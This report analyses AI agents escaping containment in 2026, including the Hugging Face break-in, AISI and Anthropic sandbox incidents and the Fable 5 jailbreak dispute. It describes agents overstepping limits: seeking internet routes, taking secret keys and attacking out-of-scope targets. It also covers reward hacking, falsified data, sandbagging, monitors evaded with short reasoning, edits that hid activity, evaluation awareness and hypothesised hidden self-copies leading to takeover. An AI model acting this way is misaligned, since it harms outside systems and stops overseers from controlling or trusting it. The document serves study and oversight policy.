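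In two cases, agents were looking for a route out and kept looking after their keepers closed one. OpenAI closed several gaps on 5 and 6 July, and its agents were on the internet again within two days. In the Trajectory Labs experiment, the agents went back to the real website after the researchers had moved them away from it. Both cases count against the reading that agents merely wander through gaps they come across, because closing the gaps should then have been enough to contain them.

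Still, these were unusually favourable conditions for finding such behaviour. OpenAI's main model was built for persistence, and many of its tasks had no legitimate solution. Trajectory Labs told its agents never to stop. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the message board the longer it let them work. In Anthropic's misconfigured tests, by contrast, Claude had an open connection but was told there was none. Anthropic saw no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own, and one of the three models stopped without being asked.

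OpenAI's review of its training suggests that some of the tendency began there. In one exercise, an agent had to make a post on a practice website show a particular time, but the website had no way to set it. The agent searched its surroundings, gained control of the machine and changed the time directly, and the training system rewarded it for succeeding. The system also rewarded an agent that was supposed to rebuild a piece of software but found the original and copied it. OpenAI found that agents probed forbidden parts of their environment more and more often over one of the training runs that produced the main model.

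The two readings therefore conflict less than they seem to. Faulty training tasks taught the model that going out of bounds would be rewarded, and a faulty container then let it do so. Carelessness contributed to both faults. That is only partly reassuring, because developers train models on enormous numbers of tasks, and OpenAI says it is difficult to make sure that every one can be solved as intended. If a few broken tasks are enough to teach a model this habit, other developers will probably teach it by accident too.

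OpenAI argues that its ordinary products are much safer than the agents in the test. In preliminary experiments after the incident, it ran ExploitGym with the instructions and surrounding software from its coding product. This setup could reduce the tendency to compromise infrastructure by more than 99%. A separate model that reviews risky actions would also have flagged most of the dangerous ones in each run OpenAI tried it on.

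The claim is plausible because plain instructions also helped in Anthropic's flawed sandboxes. Anthropic thinks clearer instructions would probably have kept Claude off the internet in its three incidents. But the hundredfold figure comes from OpenAI's own early experiments, and OpenAI says only that the tendency "can" drop that far. Instructions also have limits. The ExploitGym agents knew they were meant to use one specific flaw, and many recognised that Hugging Face was out of scope.

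Even if the figure is right, how much the reduction helps depends on the number of agents. A hundredfold reduction would have turned 700 attackers into about seven. That might have been too few to sustain the attack, since the agents relied on dividing up the work. But one agent found both the Hugging Face credentials and the first way in, so seven might have been enough to start it.

The agents of 2026 were also easier to catch than later ones may be. They tried to deceive an automated scorer but seldom thought about hiding from people. They overloaded a server until it crashed, and they left messages in plain language where staff could read them. These resemble the early, visible failures that the gradualists predicted. But such failures help only if somebody acts on them, and OpenAI's staff saw several before the agents reached Hugging Face.

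## What would warn that a system is becoming too capable to contain?

Before a model ever tries to escape, tests may show that it has the skills to do so. A later warning is that it starts to probe its limits, exchange unauthorised messages or hide what it is doing. The people overseeing it may also find activity they can't explain or realise that nobody has been reading the logs, but by then it may already have escaped.

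### The skills an escape would need

Testers have measured hacking more thoroughly than any other relevant skill. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes "The Last Ones", a simulated company network in which a model must carry out a 32-step attack, from first exploring the network to taking full control of it. AISI estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

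A month later, AISI reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished in 6 of 10 attempts. That isn't enough to show an improvement, because if the two versions were equally good, the newer one would still lead by this much nearly one time in five. But in 3 of 10 attempts, the newer version also finished Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial equipment that no earlier model had finished.

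These simulated networks have no defenders, and models are not penalized for setting off alarms, so a model that can take one over may still be unable to get out of a well-guarded container. However, AISI limited each attempt to 100 million tokens, and performance was still improving at that point, so a higher limit would probably have produced better results.

AISI also estimates models' time horizons in hacking. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes 80% of the time, measured by how long they would take a human expert. Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the best models' time horizon was doubling every eight months. By February it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 have since substantially exceeded both trends.

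Another relevant skill is self-replication, in which an AI copies itself onto other computers. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results from RepliBench, a set of simplified tasks such as buying computing power or passing a financial company's identity checks. On 11 of its 20 evaluations, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models in the summer of 2025 succeeded more than 60% of the time. The best models were good at obtaining money and computing power but struggled to install themselves on new machines and stay there. Real self-replication would require every stage to work without anyone noticing. With four stages, each with an independent 60% chance of success, an attempt would succeed only 13% of the time. However, the RepliBench results are more than a year old, and scores were still rising.

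### How early a threshold has to be

These measurements are more useful as warnings if someone has decided beforehand which level matters. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI doesn't release a model rated "High" until it judges that safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. For a model rated "Critical", it also requires safeguards during development, even if it never plans to release it. In February 2026, OpenAI released the first model it treated as "High" in hacking. It rated Astra "Critical" about seven months later.

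Part of the evidence was Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Astra might have seen those flaws in training, so OpenAI also built its test of 20 recently disclosed ones. Human experts then assessed Astra against a hardened browser and operating system. It found previously unknown flaws in both and combined them into working attacks, one of which escaped the browser's sandbox.

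OpenAI's models may have reached this level earlier. According to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, safety experts said in July that the break-in at Hugging Face showed Critical ability. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol only High, but most of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model, so both assessments could be right.

A threshold gives enough warning only if keepers can build a stronger container before models can escape the current one. If ability doubles every *T* months and rebuilding takes *L* months, ability grows by a factor of 2^(*L*/*T*) during the rebuilding. For *T* = 4.7 and *L* = 12, that factor is nearly six. If keepers believed their container would hold any model with a time horizon of up to 12 hours, they would have to start building its replacement when models reached about two hours. The 12-hour limit is only an illustration, since nobody knows what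 time horizon a particular container can withstand, but a threshold set at the point where the container fails would come about a year too late.

### Probing, messages and concealment

Testers can't tell from a model's skill how it will use that skill, so they can set up a honeypot, a tempting target placed where the model has no permission to go. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI built one around the hardest ExploitGym tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to reach the target in 56% of tests that simulated the original conditions, while Astra never did.

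AISI got less reassuring results when it gave Astra simulated hacking tasks in which internet access seemed to be on by accident. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra attacked targets outside its task in 60 of 499 runs, about 12%, when its instructions didn't mention the internet. When the instructions ruled out the internet more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. In the runs most likely to prompt such attacks, Astra always considered the scope of its task but often went beyond it.

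Smaller misdeeds show up in ordinary work. OpenAI had Astra redo the last step of 54,218 tasks that its staff had previously given to AI agents, while a monitor graded any misconduct from 0 to 4. Astra received 34 flags at level 3, and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73. Level 3 covers conduct that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to. In one case, a user had asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra took a secret key from a running service and used it to read messages.

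Keepers can learn a lot from misconduct like this while little is at stake. At other times, the warning and the harm come at the same time. AISI reports that in its July incident, an agent invited other agents to work with it and, when someone publicly challenged its code, edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. These are clear signs of unauthorised communication and concealment, but by then the agent was already targeting real people.

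### When keepers lose track

The delay between an event and its discovery is a simple measure of how well people are monitoring a system. OpenAI took a long time to discover the Hugging Face attack, and did so partly by luck. According to 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*, agents that had played no part in the attack set off the alarm on 19 July. They had found keys that the attackers left in a shared store and used them to get into OpenAI's own machines. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) cites a Reuters report that OpenAI noticed its agents' activity only after someone had notified the FBI.

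AISI caught its agents on the fourth day and stopped every run within an hour of the alert. But the alert came from general monitoring of its network, because AISI wasn't monitoring the test itself as it ran. AISI had judged internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and it admits that it didn't reconsider quickly enough as models improved.

AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* draws on interviews with 25 experts and identifies more than twenty ways in which oversight could deteriorate. AISI warns that keepers could miss some of this deterioration because nobody routinely tracks many of the properties that oversight depends on, such as models reasoning in readable text. Keepers could test their oversight by planting fake incidents and recording how many their staff find and how long it takes. They could also count the runs that nobody monitors and the alerts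 that nobody has explained.

### Why a sign may not appear

Once models solve every task in a test, their scores can't rise any further, so someone looking at the scores might think that the models had stopped improving. METR considers time horizons above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. AISI's longest hacking task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six of its tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, although AISI had limited it to 2.5 million tokens per task. This still leaves a lot of uncertainty, because a model that could solve only 61% of similar tasks would have a 5% chance of solving all six. The result is also weak evidence about longer tasks. Without the token limit, models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a time horizon.

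A model may also behave better because it recognises that it is being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. AISI put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox to see what it could learn about its surroundings. Despite AISI's countermeasures, the agent worked out the institute's name, identified one of the human operators, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

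Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, appears to be rising. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days to test Astra. It found that Astra's written reasoning mentioned being in a test in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same setting. The figure rose to 50.6% when Astra reasoned for as long as it could. In one test, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. Apollo nevertheless concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, because the model so often showed evaluation awareness.

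In OpenAI's replay of staff tasks, Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness 9.6% of the time, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. To correct for this, OpenAI compared the models only on tasks where neither mentioned a test, and Astra still received about 57% fewer level-3 flags than Sol. This makes the improvement more believable, but the correction works only if a model writes down its suspicion that it is being tested.

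A model that recognizes it is being tested can look more dangerous than it is, as well as safer. Astra often noticed that AISI's hacking tasks were simulated, and it might have held back if it had thought the targets were real. But Mythos 5 attacked real systems after persuading itself that they were part of a simulation, so a model that holds back only when it thinks its targets are real could still attack real ones.

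Monitors rely heavily on the reasoning a model writes before it acts, but that reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide. Astra tends to write less of it than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include anything incriminating. Astra also has more control over what it writes. When OpenAI gave models arbitrary rules for their reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters, Astra followed them 60.9% of the time in passages of similar length. GPT-5.6 Sol did so only 16.1% of the time, and GPT-5.5 hardly ever (1.7%).

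When OpenAI instructed Astra to carry out sabotage without alerting the monitors, Astra sometimes succeeded. It could also deliberately do badly on tests (sandbagging) without alerting monitors built to catch this. But a highly sensitive monitor that saw Astra's actions as well as its reasoning missed almost no sabotage. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra could conceal complicated reasoning inside innocent text, so it may be able to hide only misconduct that takes little thought.

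Those experiments tested what a model could do when told to. For its trends report, AISI searched more than 2,700 transcripts of earlier tests for unprompted sandbagging and found none. By the 3/*n* rule, the 95% upper bound on the share of transcripts containing it is about 0.11%. This bound covers only sandbagging that the search could recognise, in models from 2025 or earlier.

### Tests that create the hazard

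To learn the most that a model can do, testers have to remove the safeguards that would normally stop it. Otherwise, they might conclude that a dangerous model was harmless. But without safeguards, the test itself may cause the harm that the testers wanted to predict. AISI had removed the safeguards before its July incident. The Claude models that broke into real organisations were also running without their usual hacking safeguards, and Anthropic says that this is standard for such tests.

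AISI has tried a safer method in its tests of Astra, using other AI models to simulate every outside system so that Astra could attack them without affecting anyone. But Astra sometimes noticed mistakes in the simulation, and AISI doesn't yet know how much this influenced its behavior. Making a test safer can therefore make its result harder to interpret. AISI still plans to allow internet access in some evaluations, but its staff will have to justify it each time.

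### Why a sign may be ignored

Suppose a laboratory runs agents 100,000 times, and 10 of the runs are dangerous. A detector that catches 99% of dangerous runs and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones will raise about 10 real alarms and 1,000 false ones. About 99% of its alarms will therefore be false.

| Harmless runs wrongly flagged | Total alarms | Real alarms | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
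| 1% | 1,010 | 10 | 1% |
| 0.1% | 110 | 10 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 20 | 10 | 50% |

Making the detector less sensitive is the easiest way to reduce false alarms, but it will then miss more dangerous runs. Adding a second check that makes different mistakes is usually better. If the second check also wrongly flags 1% of harmless runs, independently of the first, counting only the runs that both flag cuts the 1,000 false alarms to about 10.

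When Anthropic searched its records for other incidents like the ones it had disclosed, the first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts that showed signs of internet access. One person working full-time would need about 77 years to read them at a minute each. Anthropic had Claude read them instead, and it found the four incidents the company already knew about and no others as severe. Finding the known cases is a good sign, but it doesn't show that Claude would recognise a different kind of incident, or one that a model had tried to hide.

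False alarms also cost money. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that Astra's safeguards might interrupt legitimate work. When this happens to customers who connect their own software to the model, the task stops. OpenAI's plan to reduce these interruptions is reasonable, but a company under pressure from customers could easily loosen the safeguards too much.

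OpenAI's monitor reserves level 4 alerts for misconduct that seems to be part of a broader plan. So far, every level 4 alert has been a false alarm or a deliberate test of the monitor, so the staff who receive the first real one will have reason to think it is probably another false alarm. Staff can also get used to real warning signs. AISI found cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability, so one more case is unlikely to alarm anyone.

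### Was July 2026 the last clear warning?

In AI safety, a "warning shot" is an incident that does limited harm but reveals a much greater danger. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's two investigators of the Hugging Face attack, thinks it was a major warning shot and might be the last. Platformer reports that the investigation changed her mind about what had happened. She hadn't expected so many agents or message boards, or that agents would volunteer to end their own runs early to help the others.

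Six months earlier, the typical publicly known case of cheating was a single agent altering a test so that it would pass. Now more than a thousand agents had worked together on ways to undermine their scoring. Cotra thinks another such jump could give agents the motive to keep copies of themselves running secretly inside an AI company, and that they will probably have the ability within about six months. The hidden agents could then recruit newer models and weaken the company's monitoring, and they would gain more control as the company handed over more of its work to AI.

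Cotra also thinks the July agents could easily have hidden from people if they had tried, that later groups may be better at hiding what they do, and that companies may play down what they find. She therefore doubts there will be "such a clear warning shot before it's too late" (quoted in The Peak).

The warnings haven't stopped. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) describes further cases from July that two testing organisations disclosed in early August, and more disclosures followed in the autumn. None was on the same scale, and several concerned earlier events. These disclosures don't refute Cotra's claim, which is about how clear the warnings will be. But her claim is hard to test, because a quiet year could mean either that agents were behaving well or that they were successfully hiding their misbehaviour.

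Cotra also judged that the attack was more than halfway from the cheating of six months earlier to a full AI takeover. Nobody has a way to measure that distance, and two cases are a poor basis for a trend. Hidden copies would need a lot of computing power for a long time, and any later step could expose them. Better security would make those steps harder, but the investigators from METR and Redwood Research don't expect it to be enough by itself as agents improve, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026).

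Others think the attack was far from the first warning. *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, an essay from August 2026, argues that there had been clear signs since April that models could hack and break confinement. On 1 July the security company Sysdig described JadePuffer, which it believed was the first documented ransomware attack carried out entirely by AI. Most people in AI policy missed it, according to the essay. If so, there are plenty of warnings, but few people act on them.

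OpenAI's response to the July attack was mixed. A week after the company identified its own agents as the likely attackers, its chief executive, Sam Altman, was in Washington to argue for a speedy release of its latest model. By 18 August, OpenAI was citing the attack as one of two reasons to strengthen its safeguards, and it had paused some of its training.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggested that the warning may already have come too late. He wrote that the public evidence was consistent with agents having set up lasting hidden copies inside OpenAI after 12 July. That is true, but METR's investigation covered nothing after 13 July, so its findings are consistent with almost anything that happened later. Patel's point is a good reason to independently investigate the following weeks, but it isn't evidence that hidden copies exist.

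I think Cotra is right about how serious the attack was, and later warnings could plausibly be harder to interpret. The claim that this attack might be the last warning has much less support.

### Deciding beforehand what counts

A laboratory can explain away almost any warning sign after it appears, especially if the sign threatens an expensive project. It is more likely to act on the sign if it has already written down what it will measure, what result will trigger action, and what the action will be. OpenAI did some of this with its Critical threshold, and acted before it was sure that Astra had crossed it. But the company decided for itself when the safeguards were sufficient, and released Astra two days after announcing the Critical rating. OpenAI has also promised not to accept further deterioration of its monitoring "beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that its models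 are aligned. It gave no figure for the limit, so outsiders can't tell how close the company is to reaching it.

The commitment also has to cover cases where tests may miss the warning signs. If a model solves nearly every task in a test, the laboratory should assume that the model has crossed the threshold until a harder test shows otherwise. If a model often recognises that it is being tested, the laboratory should give little weight to its good behaviour in those tests. The laboratory could set an acceptable rate of recognition before it sees the results.

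Alarms need a rule about who investigates them, how soon, and what happens if nobody can explain them. OpenAI's 30-minute rule is one example. If OpenAI had also required that after any contact between isolated agents, staff pause the test until someone found the cause, they could not have let the test continue in June.

No laboratory could stop work for each of 1,010 alarms, so laboratories have to reserve automatic stops for signs that harmless runs almost never produce. Messages between isolated agents are a good candidate. A laboratory should have to show that it has fixed the cause before it restarts, because a sign can also disappear when a model learns to hide it.

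## Can institutions be made proof against pressure and manipulation?

Even if a laboratory decides in advance when it will stop, its staff can find a reason to carry on when the time comes. The rules of AI models fail in a similar way. A language model learns what to refuse from examples of requests to refuse and requests to answer. These examples can't cover every possible request, so somebody who tries enough wordings will usually find one that gets the model to answer a request it should refuse. People who write rules for a laboratory or a regulator also have particular cases in mind, and anybody who wants an exception can look for a case they didn't foresee.

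Persistence helps people get past both a model's safeguards and an institution's rules. AI researcher Goertzel's *Un-Jailbreakable AI Models Aren’t a Thing* points out that an attacker who makes a few thousand attempts on a model is almost certain to get through, even if each attempt has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of success. Nobody will ask a laboratory to waive a rule thousands of times, but its staff may give way more easily than a model does. If a manager asks once a week to skip a check, and each request has a 1% chance of success, there is about a 41% chance that at least one will succeed within a year.

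The comparison has limits. Someone attacking a model can often work alone and unseen, while someone pressuring an institution has to do it in front of people who may object or tell a journalist. But developers can patch a jailbreak once they know about it, whereas staff who grant one exception may treat it as a precedent. Some exceptions are also justified, because an alarm can be false. A rule that allowed no exceptions would stop a lot of harmless work, just as a model that refused every doubtful request would be of little use.

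### The Claude Fable 5 affair

In June 2026, a US government demand for safeguards that nobody can get around led to the public losing access to an AI model. Anthropic had just released Claude Fable 5, a restricted version of its Mythos model. Within days, US officials heard that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had jailbroken it, apparently obtaining information useful for cyberattacks. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that because Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and withdraw the model, the Commerce Department issued an export-control directive barring all foreign nationals from using it, even those in the United States. Anthropic then cut off all public access, presumably because it had no quick way to check every user's nationality. The government had never before used such powers to restrict an AI model.

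The two sides disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. Anthropic said it might be narrow, working for only one or a few requests, and complained of having received only verbal evidence. The administration said the report came from a highly credible partner.

According to Goertzel, the government then said that Anthropic could reopen Fable if it made the model un-jailbreakable, and Anthropic answered that perfect resistance doesn't exist. His account is second-hand, but the answer agrees with what testers had found. In January, Anthropic had reported that 198,000 attempts against one of its defences produced no universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across many requests. By the 3/*n* rule, the success rate for attempts of the same kind was below about one in 66,000, with 95% confidence. In February, AISI developed a stronger attack. According to Fable 5's model card, AISI later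 jailbroke that model within hours in single exchanges and within days in longer tasks. Anyone who had read the card should have expected more jailbreaks, so a report of one did not by itself show that the model was more dangerous than Anthropic had admitted.

A condition that no model can meet either acts as a permanent ban or leads to a negotiation over what the condition means. In a negotiation, officials have to decide which failures to overlook, and a company can pressure them while they decide. A standard that specifies in advance how much resistance is enough would be harder to weaken.

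CNAS suggests grading each jailbreak by how many kinds of request it works for, whether it works in long tasks as well as single replies, how dangerous the released material is, and how many people could reproduce it. Officials would repeat the attack themselves before choosing a response, which could range from asking for a patch to closing public access. Repeating the attack would also protect companies from false reports. If a verbal report is enough to get a model withdrawn, a rival can manipulate the government just by sounding credible. There is no evidence that this happened to Fable 5, but no established procedure would have prevented it.

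By August, Anthropic had worked with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to publish a scale for the severity of hacking jailbreaks. It had also opened a channel through which anyone could report one in Fable 5 without signing a non-disclosure agreement, according to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026). Anthropic released a successor, Fable 5.1, on 1 September. Both the scale and the channel are designed on the assumption that people will keep finding jailbreaks.

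Pressure seems to have improved Anthropic's behaviour in this case. Its programme for jailbreaks that help with chemical or biological weapons still accepts only selected researchers and binds them to secrecy, although those weapons could do at least as much harm as hacking. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think the company is more open about hacking because that was why the government had suspended access. They found that most other developers behaved worse. When Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to Elon Musk's AI company in October 2025, he received only an automated reply. Developers usually grade such reports themselves. They have reasons to grade them low, because acknowledging a failure damages their reputation and a written record of a known risk could help somebody sue them.

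### How rules give way without a manipulator

An institution can abandon its rules without anyone trying to make it do so. On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had leaked past the rubber rings that were supposed to seal a joint in one of the booster rockets. Engineers had first seen damage to a ring in 1981, after the shuttle's second flight. The design allowed for no damage, but they studied it and judged that a margin of safety remained, and the shuttle kept flying. The night before the 1986 launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised against flying in such cold weather. NASA managers objected, and the company's managers overruled their own engineers.

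In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan called this gradual change "normalisation of deviance". She found that most people had followed the procedures, and she did not find managers who had knowingly broken the rules to meet a schedule. But over several years, people had come to accept damage that they would once have treated as a reason to stop. Every safe return made the next damaged ring seem more ordinary. Yet the shuttle had flown only 24 times before the accident, and 24 flights without a loss are compatible with a loss rate as high as one in eight.

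OpenAI's monitoring made a similar mistake in September 2026. On the 20th, a research model in training reached an outside chatbot from a sandbox that should have had no internet access. *What Would It Take to Restart?* (Zinner, 2026) reports that OpenAI searched its logs and found other requests that had also reached the internet. The monitor had sometimes counted these as failed attempts because the replies contained nothing useful, even though the requests had left the sandbox. If keepers count only the escapes that achieve something, they will treat a hole in the container as normal until an agent exploits it.

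Competition can wear down rules as well. Anthropic had pledged in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its main set of safety rules, to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it dropped the pledge, and Semafor reported that it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. The change is defensible, because a pause by one careful company may only hand the lead to a less careful one, and withdrawing a promise beforehand is more honest than breaking it later. But any company can argue against any precaution that takes time by saying that rivals will go ahead anyway, and each company that gives in to this argument makes it more convincing to the others.

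The people guarding an AI system may also come to depend on it. OpenAI wrote in August that the stricter security in its research environments had brought "great cost and delays" to its work. Its September pause covered training and most other work in which its best models used tools, so its researchers also lost the use of those models. As companies hand more security work to AI, pausing a model will increasingly mean losing some of their security too, which will give the staff who decide on a pause another reason to delay it.

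### Pauses and restarts

Companies sometimes stop despite these pressures, as two of the leading ones did in 2026. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks and held back its largest planned runs for longer, as Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports. It restarted those runs on 28 August. Anthropic said at the end of August that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. After the September escape, OpenAI announced a much broader pause for its most capable models.

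In late September, Reuters also relayed a report that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model had not reliably kept to its authorised scope in internal tests. This is probably the best evidence that a company can resist commercial pressure, because OpenAI acted on its own test results while rivals were releasing new models. The training pauses, by contrast, followed real escapes.

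OpenAI's September training pause ended on 1 October, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI made the decision itself and announced it on 23 October, three weeks after restarting. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents escaped sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet, and OpenAI repaired the flaws they had used. It concluded that agents had no easy way to get online without its monitors noticing. This does not rule out a harder route, or one that the monitors would have noticed too late.

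The day before the announcement, METR and Redwood Research reported weaknesses they had found in a review at OpenAI earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

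OpenAI voluntarily took the expensive step of abandoning the model that had escaped and planning a new training run, even though its training system had already penalised the escape. Zinner still asks whether the company that lost control should be the one to decide that it is safe to continue. The company knows its own systems best, but it also pays for every day of delay. Its judgement would be more convincing if someone without that cost had seen the same evidence before the restart.

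Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI is rewriting its Preparedness Framework after the break-in and its finding that Astra might have reached the critical level. Rules written before anyone had dealt with such a model probably needed revision. However, a company that rewrites a limit just as its models reach it can also loosen it. To tell whether OpenAI had done this, outsiders would have to check whether the new version requires it to stop anywhere the old one let it continue, and the reverse.

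### Investigators and embedded evaluators

After the July break-in, METR proposed that companies log every serious case of agents acting against their users' or developers' intentions and have independent researchers investigate the worst. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, investigators would be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. They might also remove parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour went away. METR expected a full investigation to take weeks or months, but its own investigators had six days at OpenAI and couldn't query the main model.

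This kind of investigation could establish why a model misbehaved and whether the planned repair would fix the cause. It wouldn't stop the first accident, though other laboratories could learn from the findings if they saw them. It would also be slow by the industry's standards, since OpenAI restarted training after 11 days. A company that had to wait for the investigators would have to pause for much longer or ask them a narrower question, such as whether a particular gap was closed.

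Evaluators embedded in AI companies could start work before anything goes wrong. In September, Anthropic committed to letting outsiders work inside the company, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. In the autumn, Anthropic agreed to give METR's staff "employee-like access" to its offices, hardware and internal systems. It excluded some subjects, including the design of its models, because leaks would be damaging.

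On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators. Apollo Research will have a team of six inside the company for four months to assess whether training rewarded models for working covertly against their developers, and whether anyone would detect such behaviour. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will study the internal workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

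The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's pledge, because the evaluators will have access only to what OpenAI thinks each assessment needs, not the access of an employee. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including evidence for a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the omissions affect what readers can judge. It may publish something it learned from talking to staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. These terms are better than silence, since readers will at least know that something is missing. But if an evaluator finds a serious problem during a training run and the company disagrees, the evaluator can do little beyond reporting it later.

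Outsiders also need staff who are willing to talk to them. In the autumn OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, on suspicion of leaking model design secrets to an outside researcher. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that they had been warning colleagues about new designs that might make models harder to understand or control. They wrote to the company that the firings were chilling its open culture and might help justify ending outside auditors' work. OpenAI replied that it had found a serious breach of trust and doesn't dismiss people for raising concerns, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Denies Firing Researchers Over AI Safety Warnings*.

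The public statements don't show who is right. OpenAI signed up the outside evaluators a few weeks later, so the researchers' worst fear has not come true. But whatever the reason for the firings, other employees will probably be more careful about what they tell outsiders. Anthropic's agreement with METR also leaves out model design, the subject that worried these researchers most. If a new design made a model's reasoning unreadable, outside evaluators might learn about it only after the company had committed to using it.

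### Stating the assumptions first

OpenAI wrote in September that it should have structured safety documents before it continues any reinforcement learning on its leading models. Ideally these would be safety cases, which are written arguments, backed by evidence, that an activity is acceptably safe. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases a goal to work towards, because each new level of ability brings behaviour that nobody has studied.

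A safety case guards against normalisation of deviance by recording what people considered unacceptable before they had a reason to accept it. OpenAI had made such a case for the training run that went wrong on 20 September. It had assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was false, and the second was only partly true, because the monitor caught this escape but had misjudged others. Because OpenAI had written both assumptions down, it could see which parts of its argument had failed. The company's public summary of the case doesn't cover what should happen after an alert, which is where the next failure occurred.

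A company can write down a safety argument without anyone testing it. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but an official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people who prepared it had treated it as paperwork and assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades. AI companies could easily do the same, especially if the writers work for a team that is waiting to start a run. A safety case is more useful when a hostile reader, perhaps one of the embedded evaluators, has to try to refute it before the run begins.

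### Audits, licences and the case against them

Most of these arrangements are voluntary. OpenAI presents its outside assessments as part of its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed in September and no court can enforce. Illinois law will require audits from 2028. Companies can't drop a legal duty when it becomes inconvenient, the way Anthropic dropped its pause pledge, but models could become much more capable before the audits begin. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of hacking tasks models can complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, it would grow about sevenfold between November 2026 and the start of 2028. An annual audit might also describe models that the company had already replaced.

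Courts may act sooner. In November California sued OpenAI, alleging that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control and a culture that put growth ahead of safety. A lawsuit can expose documents that a company would not publish. It may also lead other companies to write less down, which is the danger that Barton-Cooper and Gleave see in liability. A law could reduce that danger by protecting prompt reports of an incident and punishing concealment.

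Licensing would go further than auditing, because a laboratory would need permission before it began dangerous work. In October 2026 the virologist Angela Rasmussen compared AI laboratories with virology laboratories in *Labs With Containment Breaches Shouldn't Throw Bioweapons*. Under a licensing system like those for dangerous microbes, a government would approve the container, the staff and the type of experiment, and could withdraw approval. Someone outside the company would then decide whether work could restart after an escape.

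Dave Franz, who once commanded the US Army's infectious-disease institute, and James Le Duc, who directed a Texas laboratory that handles the deadliest microbes, distrust central control. *Nearer the Bench Than the Beltway*, from the American Society for Microbiology, reports their argument that a research organisation's leaders, rather than government officials, should be responsible for its safety. The smallpox case in Birmingham offers some support, since an advisory group approved the laboratory after half a day's visit and never learned that the work had changed. But the professor in charge was the kind of trusted leader Franz and Le Duc would rely on. The argument is weaker still for AI companies, whose leaders are competing for customers and, judging by the dispute over the firings, may also disagree with the people who work closest to the models.

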